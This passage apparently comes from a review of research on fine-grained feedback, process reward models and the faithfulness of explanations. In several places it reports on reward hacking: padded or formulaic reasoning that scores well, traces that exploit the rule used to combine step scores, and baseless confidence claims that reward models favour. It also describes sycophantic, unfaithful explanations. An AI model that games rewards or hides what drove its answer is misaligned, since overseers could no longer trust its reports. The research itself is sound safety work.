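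In one example, a model answers that a photograph shows noon and gives as its reasons a clock on a building and shadows that suggest a high sun. The correct answer is afternoon. A second model confirms only half of the explanation's claims, so visual fidelity is 0.50. A classifier gives a probability of 0.98 that the explanation supports noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, so contrastiveness is about 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57. The explanation never gives the time on the clock, which would have answered the question.

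On one set of everyday photographs, people did best when they saw a single number, the product of the two scores. Compared with people who saw the explanation alone, their accuracy was 11.1 percentage points higher and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. With either score alone, people believed wrong answers 2 to 4 points less often. Showing both scores side by side worked better than showing one, but not as well as showing the product. Each version had 30 participants and 300 judgements, and the accuracy figures leave out anyone who answered "unsure".

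When the researchers showed the same numbers under the wrong names, or simply as the AI's confidence, people did about as well as they did with the right names. They seem to have used the numbers to judge roughly whether the answer was right, not to diagnose what was wrong with the explanation. In another version, the researchers replaced the numbers with short descriptions, such as which visual details the second model had failed to confirm. Descriptions worked better than numbers for visual fidelity, but worse for contrastiveness. Telling people that a particular detail is wrong may therefore help more than giving a low score for the quality it affects.

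The best test of whether a breakdown helps people find faults would be to give them flawed reasoning traces with either one overall score or a table of scores by step and aspect, then measure how quickly and accurately they find the errors. Nobody seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is that five of Do and colleagues' six experts found separate scores meaningful, but that is an opinion and doesn't show that anyone used the scores to find more errors. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) notes a similar problem in research on AI-assisted decisions, where one study drew conclusions about how useful AI advice was for diagnosis but had only asked people how useful they thought it was. Perceived and actual usefulness can differ, as they did in Palod and colleagues' study of one-sided explanations.

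### What some papers measure instead

*DeCoRL*, by Gao, Liang and colleagues, reports a 22.7% improvement in interpretability, measured as accuracy at locating errors, which rose 22.7 percentage points, from 61.3% to 84.0%. The system divides a problem among specialised models that, for example, analyse the question, do calculations or check the logic. A reward model gives each part two scores, one for the part by itself and one for its contribution, which is how much the score of the whole solution drops when that part is missing. If a solution scores 0.9 with a part and 0.6 without it, the part's contribution is 0.3.

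Without the contribution scores, accuracy at locating errors fell to 51.9%, below that of the conventional system the researchers were trying to improve on. Scoring each part in isolation therefore wasn't enough to show where a solution had gone wrong.

Gao and colleagues also report that the average time to debug a solution fell from 23.4 minutes to 7.3. This is weak evidence because the main text doesn't say who did the debugging, how many took part, or what errors they had to find. If people did it, the result would be a kind of evidence that is otherwise missing.

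*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that estimates ten qualities, such as helpfulness and readability, and combines them in a weighted sum. Laguna and colleagues call it more interpretable than the alternatives because, with the same number of labels, it more accurately predicts which of two responses GPT-4o would prefer on each quality. People would need the scores to agree with GPT-4o in this way to understand the reward, but the study doesn't test whether they do understand it. The weights also change with the prompt, so no single list of priorities applies to every question.

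### Explaining a single score afterwards

Developers could instead keep a reward model that gives one score and work out later what it favours. The main argument for this is that a fixed list of aspects can reveal only what its writers thought to include. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *RewardExplainer* and add that broad attributes may be too vague to describe what a reward model responds to. They trained a language model to compare two responses and write several short statements about why the reward model scored one higher.

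One preference they found was for precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. In their example, a response that predicts "around 70% accuracy" becomes more impressive if it adds a claim of 80–90% confidence in the estimate, even with no basis for that figure. A rubric might well have an item for accuracy or overconfidence, but few people would think to list this trick separately.

The researchers tested each statement by rewriting the responses. If a reward model favours friendly language, adding some to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. A statement passes only if both changes have the expected effect. These are the pass rates for explanations of three reward models:

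| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o's own explanations | Best version of RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

If each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the statements would pass by chance. The fixed list did no better, which supports the objection to it, at least for this list. But more than half of the best explainer's statements also failed, even though the researchers had trained it on the results of similar tests. Some failures may come from the rewriting, because it is hard to make a response friendlier without changing anything else.

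The statements also helped improve the reward models a little. The researchers chose six suspicious preferences, added the preferred features to the worse response in pairs of responses, and trained each reward model to still prefer the better one. On a benchmark of reward hacking, where a response raises its score without becoming better, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data brought it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples added only 2.5 points.

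An explainer like this could also find behaviours that a rubric omits. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that people can't directly control an omitted behaviour, and that training may push a model towards it. A developer could search for such behaviours and add them to the rubric, each with its own weight.

Another way to explain a single score is to look inside the reward model. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) divides the score into contributions that come from different parts of the network and add up exactly to the total. Nadaf then tested 64 of these parts by replacing each one's activity on a good response with its activity on a worse one. The parts with the biggest contributions weren't the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. In one case, a part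 in the last layer contributed 5.6 points, the most of any, but replacing it made almost no difference, while replacing a part in the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points.

Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a change near the end, whereas everything later depends on the first layers. The test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations don't mean much. Still, it shows that a breakdown can add up exactly to a score without revealing what caused it. The software also can't yet divide a score among the steps of a reasoning trace.

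### The judge behind each score

With a rubric, at least the last stage of the reward calculation is easy to follow. If clarity has a weight of 2, an extra point for clarity adds exactly 2 to the reward. It is much harder to know why the judge gave that point, because the judge is usually a neural network too.

Details that should be irrelevant can affect the judge. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) tested Jev, one of the cheap classifiers that can replace an LLM judge. Mentioning how a reader had reacted to a text shifted Jev's helpfulness scores by about 16 percentage points of the scale, and using a scale with seven levels instead of the usual number lowered its humour ratings by nearly 8 points. Changing the scale hardly affected the ranking of the texts (correlations were above 0.96), so the format matters much less for choosing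 the best response than for deciding whether a response is good enough.

Comparing scores across the columns of a table can also be misleading. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's scores with people's marks for learner essays, the adjustment Jev's scores needed differed by more than a full level between traits. A lower mark for grammar than for vocabulary might therefore reflect a judge that scores grammar more harshly, rather than weak grammar in the essay. Adding more judges may not solve the problem. On five items where Jev was confidently wrong about coherence, all five judges in the study gave the top mark when the human label was one level lower. Combining judges didn't improve accuracy, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this may be because the judges share errors.

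A developer can ask an LLM judge to give a reason for each score. But that reason is another explanation by a language model, and it may not reflect what determined the score.

### High scores without faithfulness

An explanation can score well on every aspect and still be unfaithful. For example, a model might recommend a nursing job to Anna because she is patient and has cared for relatives. The facts are right, the reason is relevant and the wording is clear. But if the model would have recommended an engineering job to a man with the same history, the explanation leaves out Anna's gender, which decided the answer. The model could have written the same text if gender had played no part, so a judge who sees only the text can't tell the two cases apart. Schuff and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about swapping the system.

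An intervention test can separate the two cases. The tester changes one thing, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes in a way that the explanation doesn't account for. Gaebler and colleagues graded three of their 89 items this way, including those for sycophancy and discrimination. The grader removes the user's opinion or identity from the prompt but keeps every fact that matters to the task, then gets a fresh response from the same model and compares the substance of the two responses. According to its instructions, the original response may cite only the merits of the work and still differ greatly from the fresh one. A model often answers the same question differently, so a single difference could be due to chance, and the researchers rely on patterns across many comparisons.

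Gaebler and colleagues found that the models' ratings of the same poem or argument depended partly on whether the user claimed to like it. A review that discussed only rhythm and imagery would therefore leave out part of what determined the rating, even if its comments were accurate. The researchers didn't measure how often the reviews mentioned this influence, so their results don't show how common unfaithful explanations are.

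The rewriting tests by He, Wu and colleagues give a failure rate, though for explanations of a different model's scores. GPT-4o's explanations failed at least one of the two tests more than 60% of the time. An LLM judge separately rated whether the explanations described a real difference between the responses accurately and in the right direction, and gave them about 1.3 out of 2. An explanation can therefore seem reasonable to a judge but be wrong about what drives a score.

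Researchers can also edit a reasoning trace. In a correct version of Maya's shopping sum, the notebooks cost £7.20 and the change is £11.30. A tester could alter the notebook cost in the first step to £7.50 and let the model continue from there. If the model then answers £11.00, it used the number in the trace. If it still answers £11.30, it may have corrected the error, which the rest of the trace might show, or it may have worked out the answer without relying on the written steps.

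There is some reason to expect models to rely more on their traces when problems are hard. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a language model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to write the next piece of text. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. But it can answer many easier questions from memory. In one of their examples, the model has to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition can answer "appeal to ignorance" immediately, and any reasoning it writes beforehand may have no effect on the answer.

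Even on a hard problem, this argument shows only that the model needs to write something down. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses the words with the meaning a reader would give them. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to test faithfulness as well as validity. Rewarding traces for how they look may also make them less informative, since a model could learn to write steps that score well with the judge while relying on something else to reach its answer.

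## Does more detailed feedback improve the models that receive it?

A developer can use detailed feedback in three ways. In Maya's shopping sum, the model subtracted £8.70 from £20 and got £12.30. The developer can tell the model in writing that the subtraction is wrong and ask for a revised solution. This may fix the answer, but the model's parameters stay the same, so it can make the same mistake again. The developer can also use scores to choose training data, leaving this solution out and training the model to imitate better ones. Or the developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the faulty step less likely and the good steps more likely.

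However a developer uses detailed feedback, an improvement in the model can have several causes, because feedback on more qualities often comes with feedback on more steps, extra training or a stronger judge. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the model's explanations got better.

### Written feedback for revising an answer

*MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a model separate feedback on each kind of error. For maths problems, the model writes its solution as a short Python program. A Python interpreter checks the syntax, and prompted language models check for unclear variable names, redundant information, common-sense mistakes and missing steps. The model then revises its solution. The researchers used separate prompts because a single prompt listing many kinds of error produced good feedback on the first few and much worse feedback on the rest.

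They compared this with Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model gives general feedback on its own solution. These are the percentages of correct solutions:

| Model | Test | No revision | Self-Refine | MAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Logic (EntailmentBank) | 60.4 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| ChatGPT | Maths with irrelevant details (GSM-IC) | 72.0 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| ChatGPT | Maths (GSM8K) | 71.8 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
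| ChatGPT | Questions about a passage (DROP) | 70.7 | 45.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Logic (EntailmentBank) | 56.1 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Maths with irrelevant details (GSM-IC) | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Maths (GSM8K) | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Questions about a passage (DROP) | 72.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

MAF beat Self-Refine in seven of the eight comparisons, but in three it did worse than leaving the solution unrevised. GPT-3.5 often pointed out errors that weren't there, and revising a correct solution can make it wrong. When the researchers stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right, MAF raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM-IC from 76.2% to 91.4%, but stopping this way requires already knowing the answer.

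Nathani and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 100 GSM-IC problems, removing one kind of feedback at a time. With every kind included, accuracy rose from 73% to 79%. It was 70% without feedback on redundancy and 73% without feedback on common sense, while removing feedback on variable names or missing steps made no difference. The choice of aspects probably mattered, since it makes sense to check for redundancy when problems contain irrelevant details. But MAF also called a model several times per round to collect feedback, and the researchers didn't give Self-Refine the same number of calls. Some of MAF's advantage over Self-Refine may therefore come from having more feedback of any kind.

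Only the logic test measured the explanations. People checked whether the model's chain of statements supported the conclusion, and by that measure, revision with MAF helped ChatGPT but not GPT-3.5. The other tests scored only final answers.

### Scores for choosing training data

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps and on final answers. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. In each of up to five rounds, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a selection rule picked good ones, and the model learned to imitate them. The researchers call this reinforcement learning, but they use the feedback to choose training examples.

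One selection rule kept solutions with the correct final answer. Another kept the solution that scored highest with a reward model trained on final answers. A third built a solution one step at a time, using a process reward model to pick the best of 96 possible next steps. To train the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every step from there on as wrong. These labels cover only correctness, so any gain from them can't come from scoring different qualities separately.

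Some models first learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset, while others started with just five worked examples in the prompt. At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by its score or by taking the most common answer. Raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was correct:

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a flawed trace |
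|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Final-answer reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Final-answer reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then own solutions picked by final-answer reward model | Final-answer reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
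| Human solutions, then own solutions picked by process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on correct answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, but many more flawed reasoning traces. One flawed trace included the claim that there are 2 days in a day, but still ended with the correct answer that someone uses 12 face masks in two days.

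Human solutions and reward models account for most of the improvement in the traces. Labels for single steps added little. The last two rows differ by less than half a point, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the trace figures. The 11.4%, for example, would be 4.8% if both raters had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough.

The final-answer reward model seems to have learned to check steps, though it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a good result. Their process reward model also had few labels to learn from, and started from the parameters of the final-answer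 model. Lightman and colleagues later found a clearer advantage for process reward models with many more labels, but they didn't use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, tested separate qualities without separate steps. Their method, MARIO, trains a model with 0.7 billion parameters to write a short explanation followed by an answer. It scores each explanation on plausibility, lack of repetition, consistency and whether the answer is correct. Consistency here is

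P(correct answer | question and explanation) − P(correct answer | question),

where two reference models supply the probabilities. An explanation that raises the chance of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3. The paper describes this as faithfulness to the correct answer, but it is closer to utility, and it doesn't test how the model reached its own answer.

MARIO trains the model on weak explanations as well as strong ones. It sorts explanations into bins by their score on each quality and tags each one with its bins. The model learns what explanations with each tag look like, so researchers can get a good explanation by supplying the tags for the highest bins.

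For comparison, they trained a model with a single tag based on the product of the scores. On all five datasets, the better of two versions of MARIO was more accurate than this model, by 0.4 to 4.5 points, and gave more plausible explanations. Since both methods scored whole explanations, this is fairly direct evidence that keeping the scores for different aspects separate can help. But consistency averaged about zero on one dataset, and multiplying by a number near zero hides differences in the other scores, so a weighted average might have done better. On that dataset, the version of MARIO that used all the tags from the start was less accurate than the single-tag model.

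The explanations improved too. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, MARIO and a model trained only on explanations that led to correct answers had almost the same accuracy (66.1% and 65.9%). But people preferred MARIO's explanation for 69.7% of the questions and the other model's for 22.9%.

Ramnath and colleagues also trained a model only on explanations that led to correct answers and passed a threshold for every quality. It was less accurate on all five datasets than the model trained on all explanations that led to correct answers, by 9 points on OpenBookQA. This may be because the stricter filter left fewer training examples.

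Scoring explanations for factual accuracy did not work. A larger model judged whether each explanation was factually correct, and its reply served as the score. The small model learned to repeat safe statements. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Adding a score for varied wording stopped the repetition, but the model then left its explanations unfinished.

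Do and colleagues instead filter training data by step, using CaSE's relevance and coherence scores. They report that training on the filtered data improved accuracy on final answers, and that their filter worked better than s1, which selects examples by simpler rules. This suggests the scores are useful for choosing data. But s1 differs from CaSE in both the qualities it considers and the unit it judges, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A direct test of the qualities would compare datasets of equal size, one filtered for relevance and coherence and the other only for correct steps.

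The researchers also tested the two aspects without any training, by telling two reasoning models to keep every step relevant and coherent. Accuracy on two maths competitions rose by 1.1 percentage points on average, or about a third of a problem per 30-problem competition.

### Rewards for parts of a text

When a reward arrives only at the end of a response, training has to work out which parts earned it. Rewards for smaller parts let the algorithm compute a separate Ψ for each token:

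Δθ ∝ Σₜ Ψₜ · ∇θ log πθ(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens).

Each Ψₜ depends on the rewards from token t onwards, so a bad second sentence counts against the words in it and before it, but not against the third sentence.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested this first on toxic language. An existing classifier gave each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. One model received a single reward, 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. Another received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity before the sentence minus the toxicity after it. For example, if toxicity is 0 at the start, then 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 after three sentences, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. They add up to −0.6, while the single reward is 0.4. If an empty text scores 0, the sum of the sentence rewards is always exactly 1 less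 than the single reward, so both methods rank whole texts in the same order, and the sentence rewards add only information about where the problem is.

Sentence rewards reduced toxicity more than the single reward and kept the text more fluent. Averaged over three runs, the toxicity score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The experiment isolates the effect of smaller units well, although sentence rewards needed more calls to the classifier. The texts were continuations of at most 48 tokens and contained no reasoning.

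Their second experiment used long answers to questions about supplied passages. People marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, sentences with unsupported facts, and answers with missing information. A separate reward model learned each kind of error, and training used a fixed weighted sum of their rewards. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on people's preferences between whole answers. Both kinds of feedback took people about six minutes per question.

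On 200 test questions, the model trained with detailed rewards made fewer errors of fact and relevance. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, people preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a difference of 12 answers that could easily be due to chance.

Each reward model seems to have kept the language model from optimizing too far for the others. Without the relevance reward model, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 as the language model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward model, it answered directly and made more things up.

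In their experiment on long answers, Wu and colleagues changed both the number of scores and whether they applied to the whole text or to each part. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers would have to train four models: one with a single score for the whole text, one with a single score per part, one with several scores for the whole text and one with several scores per part. Wu and colleagues trained only the first and last. SCOPE-RL's comparison of step labels with one overall score doesn't separate the two effects either.

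Better labels may also explain some of the gain. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the one for overall preference matched people's choices only 57.2% of the time. A model trained on such an inaccurate overall score would probably do worse even if one score were enough in principle.

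### When extra rewards don't help

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many rewards for steps and found none that worked. They trained three small Qwen models on long puzzles about prices and logic. In half the puzzles, the conclusion didn't follow from the given facts, and for price puzzles of this kind the correct response was "Unknown".

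Their training algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle:

Ψ = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If every attempt is wrong and gets the same reward, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from them. On the price puzzles, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which is the right answer to half of the puzzles.

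Rewarding steps gave no useful learning signal for any of the models on either kind of puzzle, in any version the researchers tried. It ought to help here, because one failed attempt can contain more correct steps than another. The researchers split traces by sentence, by line and by explicit markers, and scored the steps with an LLM judge, checks of intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. They gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, and also tried mixing the two. They report no figures for these attempts, so some may have come closer than others.

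Adding a correct worked solution to each group did help, raising accuracy on the price puzzles from 50% to 99% for the best model, and to 61% and 66% for the other two. If five wrong attempts get −1 and the worked solution gets 1, Ψ is about 2.2 for the worked solution and −0.4 for each wrong attempt. The worked solutions probably helped by showing the model new steps, since rewards can only reinforce steps it already writes sometimes. Uesato and colleagues' model could solve more than half of its problems before training, so feedback had good steps to reinforce.

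In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) describe a different failure. They tried to reward a model for well-organised thinking when it answers medical questions. Half of their "thinking quality" score came from the trace being longer than 20 characters, 30% from words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% from numbered lists, with a penalty for repetition. The false spoon explanation would score higher if its author numbered the sentences and added a few of these words. They found that the reward at first made responses more readable but often led to reward hacking, with reasoning that didn't help answer the question.

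They also tried rewarding traces that resembled an expert's, and traces that mentioned the right medical terms. Each question came from a path of linked facts in a medical database, and the path reward depended mainly on the share of that path's terms in the trace. It didn't check whether the trace connected them correctly. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Rewards after supervised training | Accuracy |
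|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Correct answer | 79.5% |
| Path | 79.3% |
| Correct answer and path | 68.0% |
| Correct answer, with a larger penalty for wrong ones | 79.5% |
| Correct answer, with a larger penalty for wrong ones, and path | 82.2% |
| Correct answer, path, similarity to an expert and thinking quality | 55.2% |

Adding the path reward led to a gain of 2.7 points with one version of the answer reward and a loss of 11.4 points with another. Using all four rewards after supervised training gave worse results than supervised training alone. The tables have no separate run for thinking quality, so we can't tell whether it caused the drop. When the researchers skipped supervised training, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.4% with the same four rewards. The combination may have failed after supervised training because the rewards conflicted or because training was unstable.

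All four rewards scored the whole response, so these results don't show whether scoring each step separately helps. They also don't show whether the explanations improved, because Kansal and Jha measured only the accuracy of the answers.

### Written feedback during training

Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, combined written feedback with a reward based on steps. Their four small models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, practised on 2,494 physics problems. After each attempt, GPT-4o compared the solution with the correct one and found the first mistake. The reward for a solution with n steps was

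r = (number of the first wrong step) / (n + 1),

or 1 if there was no mistake. A six-step solution that first goes wrong at step 2 gets 2/7, or 0.29, and one that goes wrong at step 5 gets 0.71. The kind of mistake makes no difference to the reward. Four harmless steps at the start would raise the 0.29 to 6/11, or 0.55, without making the physics any better, although the fixed format of the solutions probably left little room for this.

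The written feedback depended on the kind of mistake. If the model had misread the problem, it was told to reread the question. If it had used the wrong concept, it received relevant formulas from a physics reference, and if it had miscalculated, it received the output of a short program that did the calculation. The model then revised its solution, and training made the revision more likely in proportion to its reward. The models received no feedback during testing.

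The table compares each model before and after this training. Accuracy is the average over five tests. The other columns show what percentage of the wrong answers on one test, PhysicsQA, contained each kind of mistake. Some rows add up to more than 100%, presumably because a solution can contain more than one kind of mistake.

| Model | Accuracy | Misread problem | Wrong concept | Miscalculation |
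|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1 → 58.5 | 9.3 → 4.1 | 38.6 → 66.1 | 52.1 → 31.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 32.5 → 53.9 | 22.3 → 12.0 | 89.7 → 68.7 | 55.0 → 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 44.8 → 64.4 | 7.9 → 12.0 | 73.8 → 42.7 | 37.8 → 38.5 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.5 → 61.5 | 8.1 → 6.4 | 50.8 → 56.7 | 56.9 → 23.5 |

Every model became more accurate, but only LLaMA 3.2 1B improved on all three kinds of mistake. A kind of mistake can make up a larger percentage of wrong answers without becoming more common, because there were fewer wrong answers after training. If these percentages hold for all the wrong answers, conceptual mistakes fell from about 34% to 27% of all problems for Phi but rose from 27% to 33% for Qwen, so Qwen did get worse at choosing the right concept. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, misread problems increased by less than one percentage point of all problems. Jaiswal and colleagues point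 out that a model given a formula may not apply it properly, and that GPT-4o may have sent some models the wrong kind of feedback.

The experiment can't show which part of the feedback helped, because the researchers didn't remove any of the three kinds of written feedback or train with the step reward alone. Their models also went through the problems 60 times with help from GPT-4o, while the models trained only to imitate solutions went through them three times without it. More practice and help from a stronger model could therefore explain much of the gain. Each result also comes from a single training run. The error percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning behind correct answers improved.

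## How should the scores of the steps be combined?

A process reward model gives a ten-step trace ten scores, but best-of-N sampling needs one number per trace before it can pick a winner. Assume for now that each step has a single score between 0 and 1, whatever qualities went into it. These are the usual ways of combining the scores p₁ to pₙ:

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes about a bad step |
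|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | It does limited damage, and good steps elsewhere make up for it. |
| Product | p₁ × … × pₙ | It can ruin the trace, and each further doubtful step adds to the risk. |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | It counts for more than in the mean, but good steps can still dilute it. |
| Minimum | the lowest of p₁ to pₙ | It ruins the trace, however good the other steps are. |
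| Last step | pₙ | If it did any harm, the final score already reflects that. |

The product of the step scores has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) also tried the maximum, on the idea that a solution might need only one decisive step.

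Suppose that trace A scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95, while trace B scores 0.80 four times. The last column shows what happens if trace A gains six more steps that each score 0.95:

| Rule | Trace A | Trace B | Trace A with six more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.895 |
| Product | 0.343 | 0.410 | 0.252 |
| Geometric mean | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.871 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
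| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A scores higher than B under the mean and the last-step rule, and B scores higher under the other three rules. B is the better choice if the step that scored 0.40 is a wrong subtraction that the answer depends on, but A may be better if that step is a harmless remark, like the one about £10 notes in Maya's shopping sum.

The six extra steps raise A's geometric mean above B's and widen A's lead on the arithmetic mean, even if they only restate the question. They compensate for the doubtful step, which is as doubtful as before. The minimum doesn't change. The product has the opposite problem, because the extra steps lower it by about a quarter even if they are all sound and necessary.

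### What a step's score means

Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule for combining step scores depends on which labels the reward model learned from. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense if each score estimates whether its step is correct, as with labels from humans or a judge. Neither rule makes sense if the scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, as with labels made by sampling ways to finish the solution from each step.

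On a hard problem, the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer might be 0.3 after the first step, then 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 as the solution takes shape. The product of these scores is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.3, although nothing went wrong, because the early scores reflect the difficulty of the problem. Multiplying them also counts the same difficulty several times, since each estimate covers all the remaining steps. Only the last score, 1.0, takes the whole solution into account.

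Zhang and colleagues tested this by having reward models choose among eight solutions. The last-step rule did much better than the product or the minimum when the models were trained on sampled labels, but worse when they were trained on human or judge labels. Two earlier papers fit this pattern. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found the last step best for a reward model trained on soft sampled labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step worked poorly for models trained on PRM800K's human labels but much better for models trained on sampled labels.

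However, a test that counts right answers favours using the last step's score, because that step usually contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that four public reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. So even when a solution is scored by its lowest step score, the result often reflects the answer rather than the reasoning. They say that relying on the last score departs from the purpose of process reward models.

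The scores of the earlier steps may still be useful during training, even if they are ignored afterwards. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the process reward model, using only its score for the last step, beat a model trained on final answers. The paper suggests that learning to score every step gave the process reward model a better internal representation of the solution.

### Same scores, different choice

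*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) isolated the effect of the combining rule by keeping the traces and their step scores fixed, with 32 traces per question from the same model. When Qwen's process reward model scored the steps, switching from the product of the scores to their geometric mean changed the chosen trace on 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 harder ones.

Accuracy was nearly the same with the product and the geometric mean. Each rule picked 447 correct answers on the easier set, and on the harder set the product picked 372 and the geometric mean 369. When the rules chose different traces, both traces usually had the right answer. A real difference could still exist, because the confidence interval for the harder set runs from 0.8 percentage points in favour of the geometric mean to 2 points in favour of the product. Raters also compared 420 pairs of traces, one chosen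 by the product and one by another rule, and for 374 of the pairs most raters had no preference.

Zheng's main test was how a trace's combined score changes when the trace loses a step. If a trace scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third step raises the product by 43% and the geometric mean by 5%, provided the other scores stay the same. The product rises whenever the deleted step scored below 1, even if the step was necessary. Maya's solution never adds the price of the pen, and its product could be higher because of that omission. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below the trace's geometric mean. In practice, a reward model may give later steps lower scores when a step they depend on is missing. Deleting a necessary step did raise the product less often than deleting an unnecessary one, so the reward models detected some of the gaps.

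In the test, Zheng deleted a step from one trace, had the reward model score the shortened trace, and put it in the pool in place of another trace. The choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven reward models and two sets of problems, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 11 combinations. Two of the other three involved Qwen's model, with gaps of only 0.7 and 1.3 points. When Zheng left out cases where the replacement had removed one of the rules' original choices, those gaps grew to 1.3 and 2.0 points but still weren't significant (p = 0.0625 and 0.0703). The evidence is therefore weakest for a model to which the comparison is most relevant, since Qwen's developers document the product as their rule.

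A changed choice also isn't necessarily worse. In 200 disagreements from the deletion test, most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases and the product's in one, with no preference in 84. These disagreements were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the product leads to a bad choice in ordinary use.

Other comparisons on final answers also found small differences. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mean, product, minimum and last step performed almost equally well, with the minimum slightly ahead. For questions about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that the geometric mean was the best or close to the best of five rules.

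Some researchers choose a rule on principle. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the mean slightly more accurate than the minimum but kept the minimum, because one error invalidates a mathematical proof. They didn't test using the last step's score, which should work best for their reward models because those learned from sampled labels.

### What a model learns from each rule

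The choice of rule can matter far more in training than in selection. Best-of-N sampling can only pick from traces that already exist, whereas a model in training can learn to write traces that exploit the rule.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained models on medical multiple-choice questions without using the correct answers. In their method, PROSE, a medical process reward model scores each step, and the lowest score becomes the reward. A response without a readable answer gets zero. Averaged over four sets of questions, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.635 to 0.740. Rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer raised accuracy only to 0.671. The models were tested on the same questions they were trained on, though a model trained on one set also improved on the other three.

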